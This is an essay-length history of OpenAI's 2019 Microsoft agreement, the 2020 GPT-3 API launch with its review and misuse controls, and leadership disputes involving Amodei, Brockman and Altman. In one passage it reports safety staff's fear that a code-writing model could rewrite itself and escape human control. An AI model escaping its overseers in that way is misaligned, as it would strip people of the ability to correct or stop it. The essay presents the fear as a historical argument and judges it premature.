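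The July announcement only implied that AGI was excluded, by using the word "pre-AGI". According to GeekWire's review of the documents, Microsoft would lose access to future models if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could make that decision until October 2025, when the companies agreed to have an independent panel verify it.

This term was valuable to anyone worried about a corporation owning AGI, because a board with no duty to make money for investors could cut off the largest investor by finding that a technical threshold had been passed. But a contract needs a definition of AGI, and the Charter's "most economically valuable work" leaves plenty of room for argument, as the programmer Simon Willison points out (Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). In 2023 the companies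 reportedly agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Any definition in the 2019 contract remains unpublished. Willison dates the end of the arrangement to April 2026.

The exclusion also applied only to AGI, meaning a system that could outperform people at most work. A model well short of that could still help someone carry out a serious attack or act against its makers' intentions, and the exclusion would make no difference if OpenAI had licensed that model.

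It also did not make the assist clause easier to honor. OpenAI would have to stop competing with a rival and assist it while that rival was still approaching AGI, when all of Microsoft's rights would be in force.

### The veto

One of those rights was a veto over mergers. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found among the exhibits, says that Microsoft's investment came with approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. The partnership agreement required approval for such decisions from limited partners who had contributed a majority of the capital. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so none of them could pass without its approval. If its $1 billion was 85% of the total, the other limited partners together had contributed about $176 million.

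Nadella testified that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, not control of the company, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2026). Brockman told Kahn in 2019 that Microsoft was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not taken it. Michael Wetter, who led corporate development at Microsoft, testified that Microsoft had never rejected an approval request.

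The veto can still matter even if all of this is true. A company is unlikely to propose a merger that it expects its main investor to block, so the absence of rejected requests shows little about the veto's influence. In 2025 OpenAI could not convert to a public benefit corporation until Microsoft agreed, and the two companies negotiated over Microsoft's share.

The power to block a merger with a competitor is a normal protection for an investor that has supplied 85% of a company's capital, but in this case it could conflict with the assist clause. In 2019 the most obvious candidate for OpenAI's help was Google's DeepMind, and Microsoft was investing largely because it feared Google. Microsoft would therefore have had strong commercial reasons to block the merger that the assist clause seemed most likely to require.

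### Amodei and the merger provision

According to Farrow and Marantz's New Yorker article, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands before OpenAI signed the Microsoft deal. Preserving the "merge and assist" clause came first, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered that someone had added a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled.

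Amodei confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed. Amodei then pointed to the text and read it aloud, and finally made another colleague confirm to Altman directly that it was there. Altman told the journalists he does not remember this. Mowshowitz, who is sceptical of Altman throughout, writes instead that Altman claims not to remember.

Much of the story comes from Amodei. According to Tech Brew, Farrow and Marantz had more than 200 pages of notes that he took while at OpenAI. Tech Brew's summary of their article cites those notes as the source for his advocacy of the assist clause. Farrow and Marantz also cite the notes for a series of tense meetings with Altman in the following months. The passages in Mowshowitz do not specify whether the journalists relied on the notes, interviews or both for the ranked list and the confrontation. The remark about the Charter is something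 Amodei "recalled", so it may be a later judgement.

OpenAI's own memo, from the same month as Amodei's discovery, describes the veto. Wetter, a witness with no reason to help Amodei, acknowledged at the trial that Microsoft had held effective approval rights over major transactions. Amodei was right about the part of his account that outsiders can check, which makes the rest more believable.

It does not establish that anyone added the provision behind his back. Before Microsoft invested, the partnership agreement may already have required a majority of limited partners to approve a merger. If so, that rule would have become a Microsoft veto once Microsoft supplied most of the capital, perhaps without the text mentioning Microsoft. That could explain why Altman denied that the provision existed. But this explanation is generous, and Altman is not reported to have offered it. It also fits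 awkwardly with a scene in which Amodei reads the words aloud and still needs a colleague to back him up.

Amodei's estimate of the damage is also open to question. OpenAI could carry out much of the assist clause without merging, by halting a training run, sharing safety research or letting its staff work for the other laboratory. None of these is among the major decisions GeekWire lists. OpenAI could not merge with the rival or dissolve itself on its own, and those would be the surest ways to end a race, because a company that still exists can start competing again. An exception for the assist clause would have met Amodei's demand, but neither GeekWire's description of the memo nor the passages in Mowshowitz mention one.

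### What the safety-minded staff got

Amodei's first demand was that the deal leave the assist clause intact. OpenAI kept the Charter's wording but gave Microsoft a veto over the most complete way of carrying out the clause. There is strong evidence for the veto. The account of Amodei making the demand and Altman accepting it comes mainly from Amodei's side, though Altman has not contradicted it in substance. The other demands on the list are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how many OpenAI met.

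OpenAI kept the formal right to decide which models to license. Brockman said so at the time, and even the filing by Musk's lawyers describes the 2019 licence as narrow. The complaint that the terms went beyond what Altman had told his staff rests on Hao's reporting, so it is much less certain how far they did. The exclusion of AGI is firmly established, but the available accounts do not show whether safety-minded staff had asked for it or OpenAI's leaders wanted it anyway.

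This is better evidence of a defeat over safety than Karnofsky's vote, which may have been about price. A senior, safety-minded employee asked for a specific protection before the contract closed, received a promise, and then found a term that weakened it. But the deal also produced the supercomputer his research needed most, which his team used to train GPT-3. He stayed at OpenAI for another year and a half and has since denied that he left because of the Microsoft deal.

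## From GPT-3 to a paid product

When OpenAI created OpenAI LP in March 2019, it wrote that it could build the most value by focusing "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". It hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI. By June 2020, it was selling access to GPT-3, the language model that Dario Amodei's team had trained on Microsoft's machines.

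### How the policy changed

OpenAI first changed its position in July 2019, when it decided to license some of its technology before reaching AGI. It still rejected building a product because that would have changed its focus. With licensing, Microsoft could serve customers while OpenAI focused on research.

On 11 June 2020 OpenAI launched a product, an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A developer's software sends text to OpenAI's servers, where the model stays, and gets back a continuation of that text. OpenAI (2020) now presented selling products as one way to raise the money its mission required. At first only selected customers could use the API, including Reddit and the study site Quizlet.

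On 22 September 2020, OpenAI announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products and services, and that this would not affect API customers (OpenAI, 2020). OpenAI was now licensing its technology, as it had preferred to do in 2019, while also selling, which it had wanted to avoid. In November 2021, it removed the API's waiting list, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start immediately (OpenAI, 2021).

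The 2019 statements were not promises, and the one from March begins with "Today, we believe". But someone who joined OpenAI that spring could fairly have expected to work in a research laboratory for years. In the launch announcement, OpenAI explained its decision to sell without mentioning the earlier policy.

In *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* (Vanian, 2020), Altman said that OpenAI probably could not succeed in its mission without steps like selling software. He said that sales would also show how useful its technology was, which academic tests could not, and he borrowed Walt Disney's line about making money to make more movies.

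Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, gives a less polished account. It draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, including some OpenAI staff under pseudonyms. One employee, called Cameron in the thesis, recalled that the API began around January 2020 as an internal tool, because OpenAI had noticed that it learned more about its large models when more of its staff could play with them. People then realized that the tool might be good enough to sell. Cameron mentioned the Microsoft agreement as "a slight incentive to try and make some money", and thought that showing OpenAI could make money would help the relationship.

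This partly supports the claim by Musk's lawyers that Microsoft wanted to press OpenAI to commercialize, since people at OpenAI were thinking about Microsoft before the launch. But Cameron described only a slight incentive and a product that staff found by accident, which doesn't show that OpenAI was acting under orders.

### What GPT-3 was

In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a much larger version of GPT-2 with nearly the same design. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. Like GPT-2, it was trained to predict the next piece of text.

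OpenAI trained the model on 300 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. About 60% came from Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that the researchers filtered from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. The rest came from web pages linked on Reddit, two collections of books and English Wikipedia. The researchers drew more heavily on the sources they considered better, so training covered Wikipedia about three times but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl.

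The paper's main finding was that GPT-3 could pick up a task from its prompt, the text a user gives it. The usual method at the time was fine-tuning, which changes a model's parameters by training it further on thousands of examples of one task. With GPT-3, a user who wanted French translations could type a few English phrases with their French equivalents, add one more English phrase, and let the model continue the pattern, with no change to its parameters. The prompt could hold 2,048 tokens, usually enough for 10 to 100 examples.

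On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score beat the best fine-tuned system, even though only that system could look things up. GPT-3 did worse on Natural Questions, which tests knowledge of finer details, scoring 29.9% against 36.6% for a fine-tuned model that also could not look things up. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes and found that the larger ones generally gained more from examples.

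Training GPT-3 took over 100 times as much computation as training GPT-2, according to estimates that Shevlane cites, and an OpenAI employee put the price in the millions of dollars. The researchers had tried to remove test questions from the training data, but a bug in their filter left some in, and they could not afford to train the model again.

Running the finished model was expensive too. At the common storage size of two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 fills 350 gigabytes of memory, while the V100 graphics processors that OpenAI trained it on hold at most 32. Anyone with a copy would have to split it across many processors working together. Connor Leahy, who helped lead an open-source effort to reproduce GPT-3, told Shevlane that the hardware just to run it would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

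GPT-3's ability to learn from prompts also made hosted access more useful. Developers who could get good results by writing a prompt needed only a way to send text and receive an answer, rather than the copy of the model they would normally want for fine-tuning. OpenAI could charge for each request.

### From withholding a model to renting one out

With GPT-2, OpenAI had tried a different way to limit misuse. In February 2019 it announced the model but withheld the full set of parameters (the weights), the training data and the code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible misuses, including fake news, impersonation and automated spam, and noted that OpenAI had predicted in its Charter that it would publish less openly for safety reasons. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark were among those who wrote it.

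OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. It published a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. It paused between releases to give people time to study each version and see how others used it before a more capable one came out. Selected research groups received the larger versions early.

Many academic researchers thought the danger was overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Fortune (2025) recalled this when Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its safety history. The suspicion was understandable because OpenAI was about to look for investors. But OpenAI had admitted from the start that others could reproduce the model and that it was unsure of its decision, which makes a publicity stunt less likely.

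Staged release gave OpenAI a few months before others built similar models. By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a similar model five times as large. When OpenAI released the full weights in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. It also reported that readers rated the credibility of the full model's writing at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the previous version's 6.72.

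OpenAI learned less from those months than it might have. It could not see what people did with the copies they had downloaded, so it had to search the internet for traces of their use. The small versions were also an imperfect guide to the large one, since a more capable model can be misused in ways a weaker one cannot. And if someone had found a serious danger in December, OpenAI could not have recalled the copies already in circulation.

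MIT Technology Review reported in 2019 that OpenAI considered staged release worth repeating, but OpenAI did not repeat it with GPT-3. It kept all the weights on its own servers and let customers use the largest model through an API from the beginning.

Shevlane argues that the API gave OpenAI much finer control than it had over GPT-2, which it could only release or withhold as a whole, for good and bad uses alike. Through the API, OpenAI could allow one application and refuse another, watch what customers generated, close accounts, and change its rules as it learned. However, a customer it turned away might find a similar model elsewhere with no rules attached.

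### An application in review

Approved customers could experiment with the API, but they had to pass a production review before offering an application to the public. OpenAI's launch page, as updated in September 2020, describes the process in enough detail to trace a hypothetical case.

Suppose a start-up builds a website where visitors type anything into a text box, GPT-3 continues it, and they copy the result. OpenAI would ask whether it currently supported this use, how open-ended and risky the use was, who the users would be, and how the start-up planned to deal with misuse. The start-up has poor answers to all of these questions. Its users could be anyone, and it has no particular use in mind. OpenAI considered open-ended applications especially easy to misuse, because they let people produce large amounts of text to order with little effort. The website would also give every visitor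 the same access to GPT-3 that the start-up had to apply for.

The start-up could return with a narrower product, such as a tool that writes product descriptions for small online shops. Shop owners would have to log in. The software would accept only a product's name and features, reject other topics and stop after 100 words. A filter would catch offensive text, the start-up would monitor its users' output, and a shop owner would have to approve each description before it appeared. Each measure matches a constraint that OpenAI listed as a way to make such applications safer.

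OpenAI's staff might then ask for a test account and try to misuse the tool. They could also check automatically that every request began with the wording the start-up had agreed to use.

If some shops found a way to make the tool write fake customer reviews, the start-up could lose its access even if it had written none itself. OpenAI could end access for uses that caused or were intended to cause physical, emotional or psychological harm, including intentional deception, harassment, radicalization and spam. It could also cut off an application with too few safeguards against misuse by its users.

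The revised tool is much safer than the empty text box but much less interesting, since the main attraction of GPT-3 was that it could attempt almost anything. OpenAI earned its money from customers, who would often want the opposite of what its reviewers wanted from the same application.

### Three reasons for an API

OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights. Sales would help pay for research, safety and policy work. Smaller organisations would be able to use a model they could not afford to run themselves. And OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily.

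The financial reason is plainly true, since OpenAI could not have charged for a model that anyone could download and run. But OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars, far more than a new service for developers was likely to bring in soon. Its early sales may have mattered more for showing Microsoft and other investors that OpenAI could earn money at all. Cameron's remark about Microsoft and the revenue target that Altman gave staff in 2022 both suggest this.

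OpenAI's point about access explains why it offered a hosted service, but not why it kept the weights private. It could have offered the service and also released the weights, so that universities and companies with enough hardware could run their own copies. It also withheld the smaller GPT-3 models, the smallest of which was about the size of the first GPT-2 version it published. For the first seventeen months, users had to apply for access. Still, there was a real need for a hosted service. Leahy told Shevlane that when his group released an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, users complained that even this was too big for them.

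The remaining reason, misuse, matters most for the dispute over safety, and there is good evidence about it. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, tested whether extremists could use GPT-3 for propaganda. Their terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute had run similar tests on GPT-2. That model had needed 10 to 12 hours of training on the manifestos of mass killers, and everything it wrote afterwards sounded like a manifesto.

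GPT-3 needed only a prompt to produce conspiratorial or extremist text. When the researchers asked it whether the figure behind the QAnon conspiracy theory was really a military intelligence official, it answered that there was no evidence for this. When they put three questions with conspiratorial answers before the same question, it answered yes. It could also imitate a conversation among several users of a neo-Nazi forum. To avoid picking only the best results, the researchers took their examples from the first or second attempt at each prompt.

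McGuffie and Newhouse called OpenAI's safeguards strong and thought copies of GPT-3 without safeguards were the greater danger. They had access through OpenAI's own academic programme, which may have made them more favourable to the company, but their experiments support the judgement. With GPT-3, an extremist could automate propaganda without the technical work this once required, so controlling access mattered more than it had for GPT-2. The study examined what the model could write, and whether such text wins recruits is harder to establish.

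OpenAI's control over access to GPT-3 was incomplete. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a Berkeley student without access to the API, asked a doctoral student to run prompts for him. He posted the self-help articles online, about one a day for two weeks, and one reached the top of Hacker News, a popular technology forum. According to Shevlane, the posts ended because Porr decided to stop, not because OpenAI noticed. The text of the articles would not have revealed the deception, which lay in where Porr posted them and in his not disclosing how they were written.

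A more serious failure involved AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which players type what they want to happen and the model continues the story. Its maker, Latitude, was one of the API's first testers. In April 2021 it emerged that some players were using the game to generate sexually explicit stories about children. OpenAI detected this through its monitoring and asked Latitude to add a filter. Players then complained that the filter invaded their privacy and blocked innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop".

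The API let OpenAI demand a filter, which it could not have done if Latitude had been running its own copy of GPT-3. But OpenAI had applied its caution unevenly. AI Dungeon had been using the API since at least June 2020, even though it was close to the empty text box, the kind of open-ended application that the production review treated as most dangerous. An employee whom Shevlane calls Robin said that OpenAI had been ahead on monitoring political content but had been somewhat surprised by this case.

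In March 2022, after OpenAI had offered GPT-3 for almost two years, its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* described more surprises. OpenAI had mainly expected political disinformation, the same fear that had shaped the release of GPT-2. But many of the hundreds of people it had stopped from misusing GPT-3 were doing other things, such as promoting dubious medical products or acting out racist fantasies. One of its main precautions had been to limit the length of the model's output, because earlier influence campaigns had relied on long articles, but in a trial the limits made little difference to how often people broke the rules.

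OpenAI also admitted that it had been slow to act on some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them. It had also filtered toxic material out of GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have, because it had thought of the model as a research project. The change in policy meant that OpenAI was now selling a model it had built for research.

These are OpenAI's statements about itself, and they give no figures for how much misuse it missed. But several are embarrassing to the company, and they describe discoveries it could hardly have made through staged release. OpenAI's third reason holds up fairly well. Although the API did not prevent misuse, it let OpenAI see some of it and respond.

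### Revenue and safety together

The best argument for the API is that controlling access let OpenAI both earn money and limit misuse. To charge for a model, a company has to know who is using it and be able to shut out people who do not pay. It can then also shut out people who use the model to do harm. A laboratory that gives its weights away loses both this control and the income from charging for access.

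Customers sometimes wanted the same things as safety researchers. As part of its alignment research, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3, called InstructGPT, to follow users' intentions, and found that developers overwhelmingly preferred it to the original. OpenAI had introduced limits on the number of requests to prevent spam, and these also helped customers control their spending.

OpenAI did not claim that this would always happen. It expected more powerful systems to take longer to test, which would reduce immediate profit. It also gave the example of fully automated copywriting, which could suit the customer but fill the internet with bad text. OpenAI promised to invest in safety even when doing so conflicted with commercial value, but the promise does not show what it would do if a large customer objected.

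### Rivals and looser rules

The first argument against the API is that it drew attention to GPT-3, which the researchers had tried to keep quiet. Cameron told Shevlane that OpenAI had delayed the paper by some months out of concern about AGI, and that the team had deliberately written "a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and with few striking examples. OpenAI published no blog post about the paper.

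The API undid this work when early customers began posting examples of what GPT-3 could do in July 2020. The most popular showed it writing working computer code. Worldwide Google searches for the model jumped in the week of 19 July, nearly two months after the paper appeared. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Empire of AI*, Hao's history of OpenAI, the launch and the recognition of GPT-3's abilities set off a rush by Google, Facebook and others into large language models.

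For anyone worried about the kind of race the Charter had warned of, this was a serious harm. But the product's effect is hard to separate from that of the research, because the paper and the API came out within weeks of each other. The paper also showed what a competitor most needed to know, that performance kept improving along a predictable curve as OpenAI added compute. Leahy called publishing GPT-3 potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone had ever done, but he thought 99.9% of the damage was done when the paper appeared.

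If he is right, the research deserves most of the blame and commercialization little of it. The paper's 31 authors included Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and several others who would leave to found Anthropic. Rivals were also building large language models before either event. Brown and colleagues cite earlier models from Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters respectively.

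Cohere in Canada and AI21 Labs in Israel followed OpenAI by training similar models, selling access through an API and adopting much the same precautionary rules. Shevlane noticed that AI21's terms of use linked to OpenAI's Charter by mistake, apparently because the company had worked so closely from OpenAI's text. No open model of GPT-3's size had appeared by February 2022, so OpenAI's lead lasted far longer than it had with GPT-2, though Cameron had expected it to last a year at best.

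The other objection is that customers would push OpenAI to relax its rules. Shevlane argues that once OpenAI had approved a type of application, banning it would hurt the businesses that depended on it, so any problem would probably lead to a change in the product rather than a ban, as happened with AI Dungeon. OpenAI listed avoiding "excessive friction" for developers among its aims.

By the end of 2021, OpenAI had opened the API to more people but limited what they could do with it in some respects, which is harder to read as simple loosening. When it dropped the waiting list, it credited its progress on safeguards and said it expected to keep streamlining the process and allowing more uses. It still reviewed applications before launch. In the same announcement, it banned adult content, because its systems could not reliably distinguish harmful material from acceptable material, and it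 prohibited material for political campaigns. Both rules turned away paying customers. The ban on adult content came seven months after the trouble with AI Dungeon.

The objection applies better to the Microsoft licence. The production review was for API customers, and in announcing the licence OpenAI did not mention any review of what Microsoft built with GPT-3. OpenAI had argued in June that it was safer to keep a model where it could withdraw access, but in September it agreed to let Microsoft, its largest investor, use GPT-3 on separate terms.

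### The dispute before the launch

According to SuperSummary's condensed version of Hao's account, safety staff at OpenAI objected to the API before its release. They were especially worried about GPT-3's skill at writing code. They reasoned that a program that could write good code might one day rewrite its own and escape human control. OpenAI launched the API in June 2020 anyway. The safety staff kept asking for tighter controls but were largely overruled.

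The summary is not entirely reliable, since it calls Dario Amodei the head of safety when he was vice president of research. But its outline fits the other evidence. The researchers had wanted GPT-3 to attract little attention, but OpenAI needed publicity to sell it as a product. Brockman, Mira Murati and Peter Welinder signed the launch announcement, and none of them had co-written the GPT-3 paper. The two groups were already at odds because, according to The Decoder, Amodei had tried to minimize Brockman's influence over the language models.

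The fear was premature, because GPT-3 produced text, and no text it produced could alter the parameters on OpenAI's servers. But the objectors were right that its coding ability was important, as demonstrations that July showed, and by 2021 OpenAI was offering Codex, a separate model for writing code. The objectors may also have worried that if OpenAI released this model despite their objections, it might do the same with one that could act on its own.

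Not everyone who cared about misuse opposed the launch. Robin, who joined OpenAI's meetings on risky applications, described the API as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2". Someone who had watched other groups reproduce GPT-2 within months could easily have seen hosted access as safer and wanted the product to succeed for that reason.

The summary of Hao's account does not specify what the objectors asked for, so it is unclear how badly they lost. If they wanted OpenAI to keep GPT-3 inside the laboratory, they lost completely. But they may have wanted OpenAI to start with a few customers, examine each application and keep the power to cut people off, all of which it was doing by September 2020, at least for everyone except Microsoft.

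## The struggle over who ran research, 2017–2020

By the time OpenAI launched the GPT-3 API in June 2020, Dario Amodei, whose team had built the model, and Greg Brockman, who helped sell it, had been at odds for almost three years. They quarreled mostly over who should run OpenAI's research and who deserved credit for it.

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Berber Jin, which the Greek newspaper To Vima also carried. They rarely identify their source for a particular story. By the time they published, OpenAI and Anthropic were open rivals preparing to go public, so many of the people they interviewed had something to gain from one version or another. Farrow and Marantz, who had Amodei's notes, describe some of the same episodes in the New Yorker, and Musk's lawsuit produced documents and sworn testimony about a few of them.

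### The dismissals of 2017

Dario Amodei and Brockman started on good terms. In 2016 Brockman often visited the San Francisco house that Dario shared with his sister Daniela and Karnofsky. After Dario joined OpenAI that year, the two stayed up late together training AI agents to play video games.

Brockman, Dario and Karnofsky had already argued about what to tell the public, at the house in early 2016. Brockman said that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers should inform all 300 million Americans. Dario and Karnofsky doubted it was wise to broadcast the boldest forecasts, and Dario wanted to tell the government first. Hagey and Jin report that Brockman later saw this conversation as showing a core difference between OpenAI and Anthropic.

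Musk caused the first serious damage in 2017. Universe, an early OpenAI project meant to teach AI agents to use computers as people do, was floundering. Musk, then the main donor, asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet listing every employee and the important contributions each had made. OpenAI then dismissed between 10% and 20% of its staff of 60. One of those dismissed later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei was horrified to watch his colleagues lose their jobs one by one, and thought the dismissals needlessly cruel.

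Altman gave a similar account under oath in May 2026. According to Emma Roth of The Verge, he said Musk had required Brockman and Sutskever to rank the researchers and "take a chainsaw through a bunch", which did "huge damage" to OpenAI's culture. Altman was defending himself against Musk's lawsuit and had a strong motive to blame him, but his testimony matches Hagey and Jin's account of who gave the order and who carried it out.

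OpenAI was hiring at the same time. Its tax returns, among the trial exhibits listed by The Verge, show 52 employees for 2016 and 99 for 2017, so the dismissals look more like a judgement on particular people than a way to save money. The episode wasn't about safety or commerce, but it left Amodei with a low opinion of Brockman and Sutskever as managers, and he acted on that opinion for the next three years.

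### Selling AGI to governments

In the autumn of 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as an adviser on ethics and policy. Hedley gave OpenAI's leaders a presentation on how the laboratory might prevent an arms race. OpenAI could first coordinate other AI companies, then bring them together with the American government, and eventually help create something like an international regime for advanced AI.

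Brockman suggested that OpenAI could raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, so as not to destabilize the world order. Those powers include Russia and China. Amodei considered the idea tantamount to treason and thought about quitting, according to Hagey and Jin.

Farrow and Marantz give a harsher version, which Mowshowitz quotes. In their account, the idea became known inside OpenAI as the "countries plan". Jack Clark told them that Brockman wanted to "set up, basically, a prisoner's dilemma". Each government would pay OpenAI for fear of what would happen if only its rivals did, even if all of them would have preferred that nobody paid. Executives discussed the approach with at least one potential donor. Later that month, the executives abandoned it after several employees had talked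 about quitting.

Brockman says he was not serious. OpenAI has called the claim that it meant to play world leaders against each other "ridiculous", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*. But Farrow and Marantz cite several people involved and documents from the time. The plan also reached a donor, which would not normally happen with a joke.

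Brockman had also been thinking about governments before Hedley's presentation. In a July 2017 email to Musk, he sketched a path from a nonprofit to a for-profit and then to a "government project", with no date for the last step. He may have meant a publicly funded programme rather than a sale. Farrow and Marantz report that Altman also made the case to American intelligence officials that summer for billions in federal funding, saying that China already had its own "A.G.I. Manhattan Project". He promised one official evidence for this but never sent it.

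OpenAI's leaders probably had serious discussions for a few weeks about selling to all the nuclear powers, but it is much harder to say whether they would ever have done it. Clark and Brockman also disagree about the motive, which could have been to keep the peace between those countries or to exploit their rivalry.

This was the only episode in the struggle in which a way of raising money was openly at odds with safety, and the people worried about safety won. Hedley believed that they won because Altman "would lose staff" if people carried out their threat to resign, and that this mattered more to Altman than the danger of a war between great powers.

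### Altman's two promises

The 2017 talks with Musk had damaged trust among Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who remained at OpenAI. In September, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgements because they did not understand what he wanted. That month Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and later joined OpenAI's board, told Musk that Altman had "lost a lot of trust" in the other two and planned to take ten days away from OpenAI to consider whether to keep working with them. Both messages are among the exhibits listed by The Verge.

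When Musk left in February 2018, Altman needed to hold the laboratory together. He met Amodei, and they agreed that the staff had no faith in Brockman and Sutskever's leadership after the dismissals. Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman agreed.

Soon afterwards, in a meeting about who would report to whom, Brockman mentioned that Altman had told him and Sutskever that they could fire him if they ever thought he was doing a bad job. Amodei felt this conflicted with the promise he had received.

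All three parties to the second arrangement have confirmed that it existed but describe it differently. Farrow and Marantz call it a secret deal in which Altman got the title of chief executive and agreed to resign if the other two thought it necessary. Altman disputes this and says he took the job only because he was asked to. Brockman told Farrow and Marantz that Altman had offered, unprompted, to step down if the other two both asked him to, and that they had objected to the idea. The board was alarmed when it later learned of the pact, because only the board was supposed to have the power to remove a chief executive.

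Altman could have kept both promises literally, since Brockman and Sutskever might have no authority over Amodei and still be able to remove Altman, who did have authority over him. But a chief executive whom two colleagues can dismiss will hesitate to overrule them, and Amodei had asked for Altman's assurance because he didn't want to work under those two. It is unclear which promise came first. If Altman had already made his offer to Brockman and Sutskever, he withheld from Amodei the fact most likely to change Amodei's mind; otherwise, he weakened a promise he had just made to Amodei.

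A more generous explanation is that Altman offered to step down on request to reassure Brockman and Sutskever. They had recently told Musk that nobody should have absolute control over AGI, and they had told Altman that they doubted his motives. This would explain the offer, but not why Amodei had to hear about it from Brockman.

Amodei encouraged colleagues to speak up about safety during this period. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, testified in 2026 about a meeting at which Musk announced that Tesla would soon compete with OpenAI for engineers. Achiam told Musk that his hurried approach to AGI was unsafe and "reckless", and Musk called him a jackass. Amodei and another colleague, David Luan, later gave Achiam a trophy with a golden jackass and the inscription "Never stop being a jackass for safety", according to The American Bazaar (2026). Achiam was recalling events from eight years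 earlier, but he had no obvious reason to flatter Amodei, who by then headed a rival company. The trophy suggests that Amodei was concerned about safety before he left OpenAI. It is weaker evidence about his quarrel with Altman and Brockman, because Achiam had challenged Musk.

### Keeping Brockman off the language models

After Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, did the early work behind the GPT series, Brockman wanted to join the research. Dario Amodei, the research director, did not want him involved at all. Daniela Amodei, who led the language project with Radford, told Brockman that he could not join.

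Brockman appealed to Altman, who lobbied Dario on his behalf and then asked Daniela whether there was any way Brockman could join the project. She offered to step down as its leader rather than have him on it. Altman asked her to stay and said he would find another solution.

At a later staff meeting, Dario listed his reasons for excluding Brockman, including that Radford did not want to work with him. Radford was mortified and felt that senior executives were using his preferences in a proxy war. Brockman and Altman reluctantly gave in.

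Hagey and Jin are the only source for most of this. They do not date it, but it must have happened before Amodei's promotion in 2019. According to them, neither side gave a reason related to safety or money. The Amodeis may have had a safety reason, since their circle regarded work on language models as part of making AI safe and may have feared that Brockman would run it for other purposes. But the only objection Hagey and Jin specify is that a colleague did not want to work with Brockman.

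The Amodeis won the dispute outright, keeping control of the project that produced GPT-2 and GPT-3 against the wishes of the chief executive and a co-founder. Brockman, who was excluded from building the models, helped turn GPT-3 into a product.

### Credit and a promotion

Amodei's standing at OpenAI rose with GPT-2 and GPT-3, but he did not always feel properly recognized. He told people that Altman played down his role. It annoyed him that Brockman discussed subjects such as the Charter on a podcast, when Amodei had contributed more to them. In 2018 Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide for an important meeting. When Amodei asked who the slides were for, Brockman said that he and Altman were meeting Barack Obama. Amodei was angry that they had left him out.

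These grievances can look petty, and some probably were, but they had practical consequences. The people who met former presidents and explained the Charter in public shaped how outsiders understood OpenAI, and Amodei thought he had done more of the work than they had.

In 2019 Amodei asked to become vice president of research, and Altman agreed. In November Altman told the board by email that Amodei would report directly to him and would receive the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. He added that Amodei had promised not to run down colleagues' projects that he himself had no faith in.

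The email is valuable evidence because Altman wrote it at the time and sent it to people who could hold him to it. It shows that Amodei got the title, the direct line to Altman and the equal treatment he wanted. Amodei had confronted Altman five months earlier over Microsoft's power to block a merger, and had kept his position despite that dispute. The last clause also suggests that the resentment was mutual, since some of his colleagues evidently felt that the head of research was disparaging their work.

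### The accusation of plotting

In early 2020, after a few months of peace, Altman called the Amodeis to a meeting and accused them of scheming to undermine him by urging colleagues to complain about him to the board, according to Hagey and Jin. They denied it. Altman said he had heard it from another top executive, so Daniela brought in that executive, who had no idea what Altman was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began to shout at him.

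Farrow and Marantz tell nearly the same story, partly from Amodei's notes. According to those notes, Altman said he had it on "good authority" that Amodei and Daniela were planning a coup, and Daniela "lost it". In the most damaging exchange, Altman says "I didn't even say that" and Daniela replies "You just said that". The source for that exchange had been briefed on the meeting but may not have been there. Altman told the journalists that this was not quite how he remembered it, and that he had accused the Amodeis only of "political behavior".

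Altman therefore agrees that he made an accusation of some kind. The dispute is over how serious it was and whether he misrepresented his source and then denied his own words. Two sets of journalists gave similar accounts, though they may have relied on some of the same people. The executive, who could settle part of the dispute, remains unnamed.

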